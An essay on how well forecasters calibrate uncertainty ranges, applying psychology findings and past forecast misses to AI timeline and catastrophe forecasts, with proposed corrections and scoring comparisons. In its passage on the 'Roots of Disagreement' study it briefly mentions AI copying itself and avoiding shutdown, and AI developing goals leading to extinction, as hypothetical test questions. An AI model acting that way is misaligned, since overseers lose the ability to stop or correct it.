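Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that people's ranges are too narrow because they start from a best guess and don't move far enough from it when they set the two ends. Block and Harper tested this by having students write down a best guess first. If the explanation were right, this should have left the students' overconfidence unchanged or made it worse, but their overconfidence fell. Students who saw somebody else's guess shifted their estimates towards it, but they were no more overconfident than students who saw none. A starting guess can therefore put a range in the wrong place, as the old MATH record apparently did for the superforecasters, without being the reason ranges are narrow.

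How people express their doubt seems to matter more. Winman, Hansson and Juslin, in *Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004), found that overconfidence almost disappeared when people judged the probability that a given range contained the answer, instead of producing a range themselves. In an older experiment, people's 98% ranges missed the answer 34% of the time when they named the values themselves and 5% when they gave probabilities for values the experimenters had chosen. In a Carnegie Mellon dissertation, Haran built a method on the same idea. People see all the possible values divided into intervals and give a probability for each, which forces them to consider values they would otherwise ignore. This reduced overconfidence and sometimes eliminated it. But the Survey of Professional Forecasters has long used a similar format, and its economists are still overconfident when forecasting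 more than a year ahead.

Soll and Klayman found that people were also less overconfident when asked for each end of a range separately, perhaps because they then think of reasons for a low answer and reasons for a high one. The order of the questions can matter too. In another experiment, 98% ranges missed 8% of the time when people gave the middle of their distribution first and 16% when they began with the extremes. Neither method guarantees good ranges. The finance executives answered separate questions about each end, and their ranges still contained the outcome only 36.3% of the time.

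Warnings and feedback bring modest gains. In Block and Harper's experiment, a printed warning against overconfidence raised coverage of 50% ranges for unfamiliar quantities from 29% to 38%. Alpert and Raiffa showed some groups their results and urged them to set their extreme values further apart. On the next ten questions, misses of the 98% ranges fell from 39% to 23%, still more than ten times the intended 2%. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, trained people successfully in as few as three sessions, but the skill carried over only modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. Practice on general knowledge questions may therefore not improve someone's AI forecasts.

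Feedback outside the laboratory is slower, and people respond to it less. Boutros and colleagues found that after a return fell outside an executive's range, the executive's next range was only about 15% wider, or two percentage points. By the ninth miss, they found no widening. The most overconfident quarter of executives widened their ranges by 3% after a miss, compared with 24% for the least overconfident quarter. AI surveys that run at most once a year give respondents no more practice than these executives had, and many of the questions change between rounds.

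In a reply quoted in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), the psychologist Jonathan Baron doubts that any mathematical fix works consistently and puts more hope in psychological methods. Combining many people's forecasts is a partial exception. Averaging whole distributions, as AI Impacts and the Scenario Modeling Hub did, adds uncertainty that individuals leave out. Taking the median of each percentile, as Hadshar did for the 2022 tournament, doesn't do so reliably, so overconfident forecasters can still produce an overconfident group range.

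*Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* shows both the benefit and the limit of combining forecasts. Over 13 rounds, an ensemble of models generally gave wider ranges than human forecasters, and its 50% ranges for deaths contained more than half of the outcomes. But from about mid-August 2021, every approach in the comparison predicted too few deaths, because all of them predicted a decline that did not happen.

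## What the record changes about trust in current AI risk forecasts

The AI risk forecasts available in 2026 include dates by which AI will gain certain abilities, probabilities of catastrophe, and sets of scenarios. The LEAP panel's experts gave a 50% range of 2039 to 2065 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), if it arrives before 2100. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the same panel estimated the chance that, by 2100, an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put it at 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and at 10% if it progresses rapidly, and neither estimate has a range. The OECD's four scenarios for 2030, written for governments, have no probabilities.

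A past record is most useful for the dates, because a grader can measure how often similar ranges held and adjust the new ones.

### Widening a range

Suppose a group's 80% ranges have contained only 60% of outcomes. By the bell-curve calculation used for the finance executives, a range that contains 60% of outcomes extends 0.84 standard deviations on each side of the mean, while one that contains 80% extends 1.28. The group's ranges should therefore have been 1.28/0.84 = 1.5 times as wide. The same factor applies to ranges at other levels, because the group has underestimated the standard deviation. Its 50% ranges would contain only about 34% of outcomes.

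LEAP's median year for AGI is 2050, and the panel's range runs from 2039 to 2065. Multiplying the distance from the median to each end by 1.5 gives a range of 2033 to 2072. This method can produce impossible dates, because with the factor of 2.4 from Hypermind's record, the range would start in 2023, three years before the survey.

Stretching the waiting times in proportion avoids this problem. In 2026, the start of the range was 13 years away and the median 24 years away, a ratio of 1.85. Raising that ratio to the power of 1.52 gives about 2.5, which puts the new start a little over nine years away, in 2035. The same calculation puts the end in 2076.

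The result depends heavily on whose record the grader uses. Using the AI Digest respondents' 77% coverage would hardly change LEAP's range, which would become 2038 to 2066. But those respondents were forecasting one year ahead, and LEAP has no settled record of its own on dates decades away. A short record also makes the factor very uncertain. If six out of ten independent ranges contained the outcome, long-run coverage could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%, and the right factor anywhere from 3.8 down to 0.8.

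Some forecasters already make such corrections by judgment. In August 2026, Brendan Halstead's version of the AI Futures Project's model gave a 70% chance that an automated coder would arrive by January 2030 and nearly 90% that it would arrive by January 2035. An automated coder is an AI that a company would rather keep than its software engineers. Halstead thought the model was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. Moving a date from the 90th percentile to the 80th, or from 1.28 standard deviations to 0.84, is the same correction as the one above. Halstead's change only made late arrival more likely, but three months later he and his colleagues came to expect earlier dates because METR had estimated faster progress at Anthropic.

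### When the misses are on one side

Most of the benchmark score forecasts that missed were too low. The equivalent error in a date forecast is a range that starts too late, and extending the end of the range doesn't prevent it.

Suppose 41% of outcomes came before a group's 50% ranges and 25% came after them. A quarter of outcomes should fall after a 50% range, so the late end is in the right place and only the early end has to move. If the errors follow a bell curve whose centre is off to one side, the early end should be twice as far from the stated median as it is now. For LEAP's forecast, again measured in proportional waiting times, that puts the early end at 2033.

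| Correction to LEAP's 50% range | New range | Outcomes expected before it | Outcomes expected after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2039 to 2065 | 41% | 25% |
| Widen both ends | 2035 to 2076 | 32% | 18% |
| Move the early end only | 2033 to 2065 | 25% | 25% |

Both corrected ranges would contain half of the outcomes, but the one-sided version is nine years shorter. The median would also move, to about 2043.

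It is less clear that LEAP's forecast needs this correction. The panel's definition of AGI excludes physical work, so the robot milestones that came later than the 2016 survey forecast matter less here than the mathematics milestones that came earlier. But the definition requires AI to do most of the tasks in every office profession, and many of these call for judgment that a computer can't easily check. When METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. Naam found that the length of task AI could do inside OpenAI grew more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's tests implied. Moving the early end of the forecast to 2033 therefore seems reasonable, but there is little reason to make the late end earlier as well.

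The right correction also depends on who made the forecast. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it somewhat, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Todd thinks readers would have done well to assume that anything a leader predicted within six months would take six to 18 months. This correction is also one-sided, since it can lengthen the predicted wait but not shorten it.

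Such a rule can become outdated when the forecasters change their views. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks two years sooner than the median expert did. On this question, anyone who still moved superforecasters' forecasts earlier, because they used to expect slower progress than experts, would have widened the gap between the two groups.

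### Using the past misses themselves

*Conformal prediction* builds a range using only the sizes of past errors, without assuming a bell curve. The AI Digest survey's median forecasts missed by 0.7, 7.1, 12.6 and 20 points on its four benchmarks scored as percentages. If a fifth forecast is no different in kind from these four, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere among the five, so it has a four-in-five chance of being no larger than 20 points. A forecast of 60% on a new benchmark therefore gets an 80% range of 40% to 80%.

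The range can also account for the direction of the errors. One of the four forecasts was 7.1 points too high, and the other three were up to 20 points too low. The next error has a three-in-five chance of falling between these extremes, which gives a 60% range of 53% to 80%. Most of that range lies above the forecast, as it should if forecasters tend to underestimate scores. Calculating an 80% range the same way takes at least nine past errors.

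The method assumes that the future will resemble the past cases, but all four errors here come from 2025. A year of much faster progress could make every forecast miss by more than 20 points. The method is harder to apply to dates, because the error is unknown until the event happens, and leaving out events that haven't happened would make the next range too early.

### Scenarios as a basis for policy

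LEAP described two scenarios for 2030 to get its forecasts of catastrophe. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at both cognitive and physical tasks. Neither these scenarios nor the OECD's include AI that is far ahead in mathematics but behind in housework. Adding such a scenario would help planners more than adding one with progress at a speed between slow and rapid.

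A planner could also mistake the gap between the median forecasts for two scenarios for the full range of likely outcomes. The median expert expected Americans to report $46 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2031 in the slow scenario and $70 billion in the rapid one. But reported losses grew from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, and the same rate of growth would take them to about $86 billion in 2031, above both medians. The experts' uncertainty was wider than the gap, since they gave a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more in the rapid scenario.

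### Probabilities of extinction

Participants in the 2022 tournament estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Grace and colleagues list each group's median along with their own survey's answers.

| Group | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | The same | 3% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts, 2022 | The same | 2% |
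| General existential risk experts, 2022 | The same | 4.75% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extremely bad long-run outcomes from HLMI, such as extinction | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, in three wordings | 5% or 10% |

The tournament's medians have 95% intervals, such as 0.10% to 0.75% for superforecasters and 0.49% to 10% for AI experts. Like the band around the HLMI curve, these intervals show only sampling error. Individuals disagreed far more than the medians suggest. A commenter on the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* left out seven people and calculated that the middle 90% of the tournament's remaining answers ran from about one in a million to 37%.

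The wording of the question also matters. In the 2023 survey, 47% of researchers gave more than a 10% chance to AI causing extinction or disempowerment. Among those asked only about cases where people fail to control AI, 51% did. The second question covers fewer ways for the disaster to happen, so its answers should have been lower. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates gave answers nearly six orders of magnitude apart depending on how they were asked about existential risk from AI. Their estimates fell sharply when they saw examples of the odds of other rare events.

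These probabilities of human extinction can't have a coverage record, because each is a single number for one unprecedented event. Their calibration can't be checked either. To tell a 3% risk from a negligible one, a grader would need about 100 independent cases of the same kind in which the event didn't happen, and no such set of cases exists for human extinction.

Waiting for the outcome wouldn't do much to show which forecast was more reasonable. Suppose one forecaster gives a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100 and another gives 0.12%. If the century ends safely, the second forecaster will have given that outcome only 1.25 times the probability the first did. If humanity dies out, nobody will be left to grade the forecasts. Any grade people give will therefore favour the lower estimate, even if the higher one was more reasonable.

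### Short-run accuracy and estimates of risk

Another approach is to trust the risk estimates of people who did well on questions that already have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this by comparing each participant's accuracy on the 38 settled tournament questions with their estimates of several long-term risks. The correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants held no consistently different view of the risks.

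With all 169 participants, a true correlation of 0.2 would have been statistically significant about three times in four, so a strong relationship is unlikely, but a weaker one could have gone unnoticed. Thirty-eight questions measure a person's skill imprecisely, which pulls the measured correlation towards zero, and only a few of the questions were about AI.

The tournament did show a clear pattern with a different measure of skill, how well people predicted one another's answers. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* reports that the best fifth of superforecasters on this measure put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, compared with 7% for the worst fifth. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The paper suggests that the best predictors probably understood the opposing arguments best. But people who assume that others agree with them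 predict better when their own views are common. That alone could produce the pattern if most participants thought the risk was low.

*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey about the prospect of conscious computers, found that participants' skill at predicting other people's answers was mostly unrelated to what they themselves believed. Only four of about 50 correlations were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce two or three. Participants who predicted better did tend to expect faster growth once digital minds exist.

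Even if short-run skill were clearly linked to risk estimates, that skill might not last over longer periods. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) cites a review in which 38% to 39% of technology forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, but only 14% of those for later dates. *Forecasting AI Progress*, a 2020 research agenda with the same title as the 2019 follow-up survey, listed the link between short-term and long-term calibration as an open question. The tournament's next set of answers, due in 2030, will test that link over eight years. For example, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists.

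### Does faster progress mean more risk?

If forecasters underestimated what AI would be able to do, perhaps they underestimated the danger too. LEAP's answers give a rough idea of how much this could matter. If the risk of catastrophe is 2% in the slow world and 10% in the rapid world, someone who gives the rapid world a 20% chance should put the overall risk at 3.6%. Raising that chance to 50% brings the risk to 6%. Medians don't combine exactly like this, but the calculation shows that the argument is sound and that, on these figures, a surprise about speed alone can't justify a risk estimate above 10%.

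The benchmark record also doesn't justify fully adopting the rapid-progress scenario, which requires AI to outperform people at physical work too. Many on the panel thought rapid progress would leave society less time to adapt, but some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before any disaster killed a tenth of humanity.

The opposing view is that the record is about dates and provides no evidence about harm. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, supports much of this view. In spring 2023, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks studying and debating the issue for the study. Afterwards, the median worried participant gave existential catastrophe from AI a 20% chance by 2100, and the median sceptic gave it 0.12%. Yet the groups gave almost the same chance, 88% and 90%, that AI would exceed people at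 nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100.

The worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. The groups also differed on how often AI would develop goals that could lead to extinction, and how hard it would be for AI to kill everyone. They looked for questions that events could settle by 2030, and found that progress in many AI abilities was a weak test of their disagreement. One of the best questions was whether an evaluator such as METR would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down, but they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between them.

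Earlier dates for powerful AI raise the risk by 2100 because they leave more years in which something can go wrong. If powerful AI comes in 2035 instead of 2060, there are 65 years of risk before 2100 instead of 40. If the risk each year is small and constant, that raises the total by about 60%, which would take the sceptics' forecast from 0.12% to about 0.2%. They would have to be wrong about harm as well as dates for their forecast to come anywhere near 20%.

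Since forecasters have missed in both directions, another response is for everyone to be less confident. For a date, that means a wider range, but for a single probability it is unclear which way to move. One could move each estimate towards 50%, for example by dividing the logarithm of the odds by the same 1.52. Although meant to be neutral, this would raise 0.38% to 2.5%, 3% to about 9% and 20% to about 29%. The 50% target also assumes only two outcomes, extinction and survival. Someone who listed permanent disempowerment as a third outcome would move their estimates towards a third instead.

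Past results don't support moving all forecasts towards 50% either, since many of the unlikely events in the tournament's questions didn't happen. One surprise like the Olympiad gold medal isn't enough evidence that all the superforecasters' low probabilities should be several times higher. The effect of question wording and the size of the disagreement are better reasons to doubt a 0.38% or a 20% chance of extinction, but neither is a reason to prefer a higher or a lower figure.

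Forecasters' errors about benchmarks may also be a poor guide to their errors about society. AI Digest's respondents got most benchmark scores about right but overestimated public concern. A useful record on harm would have to come from forecasts of harm, which LEAP has begun to collect. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. If it happens by then, they expected a 25% chance of it coming by 2031 and 50% by 2035. This implies about a 16% chance by 2031 and 31% by 2035, so we can start to learn from the forecast within a few years.

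Forecasts of society's response may be harder to grade than forecasts of benchmark scores. The panel's experts gave a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The order didn't count, because Anthropic had already released the models. If the order had come before their release, it might have counted, well before 2028.

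### Whom each score would favour

Even for forecasts of dates, the choice of measure can change who looks more trustworthy. For example, in August 2026 Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder was November 2027, with an 80% range from January 2027 to April 2030. Lifland's median was January 2030, with a range from June 2027 to October 2070. If the automated coder arrives in February 2028, both ranges will contain the date, but Kokotajlo's median will be off by 3 months and Lifland's by 23.

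| Measure | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from median to outcome | 3 months | 23 months | Kokotajlo |
| Brier score for "by the end of 2027" | About 0.28 | About 0.03 | Lifland |
| Range contains the outcome | Yes | Yes | Tie |

The Brier scores use probabilities of about 53% and 18%, which come from spreading each forecast's probability evenly between its published dates. Kokotajlo's median was far closer to the event, but his score is much worse because the deadline fell just before it. With a deadline of March 2028, he would have the better score. A grader can avoid this dependence on a single deadline by scoring many deadlines or the whole distribution.

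If the automated coder arrives in December 2030 instead, Lifland's median is closer and only his range contains the outcome. But Kokotajlo still gets the better (lower) interval score, about 10 compared with 43 for Lifland, because his range is much narrower and misses by only eight months. A planner who would suffer badly if the automated coder arrived later than forecast might still prefer Lifland's range.

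Ranking forecasters by coverage alone would reward them for being vague. In January 2026, according to the same commenter on the survey of AI safety leaders, Kokotajlo's 80% range for superintelligence ran from 2027 to 2195 and Lifland's from 2028 to 2165. Such ranges may reflect how little anyone knows, but the outcome is unlikely to fall outside them, and nobody alive today is likely to see it if superintelligence arrives too late. On AXRP, Lifland described the same trade-off for scenarios, saying that vague statements are more likely to be true but that working out a specific hypothesis in detail is valuable even if it is unlikely.

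Penalising wide ranges solves that problem but doesn't add evidence. Lifland and colleagues inferred an acceleration from METR's November report. This could be treated as a miss for their model, which would mean widening its next range, or as a sign that AI has begun to speed up its own development, which would make older errors a poor guide. Forecasts of 2027 depend heavily on which interpretation is used, and a single surprise at one company isn't enough evidence to choose between them.
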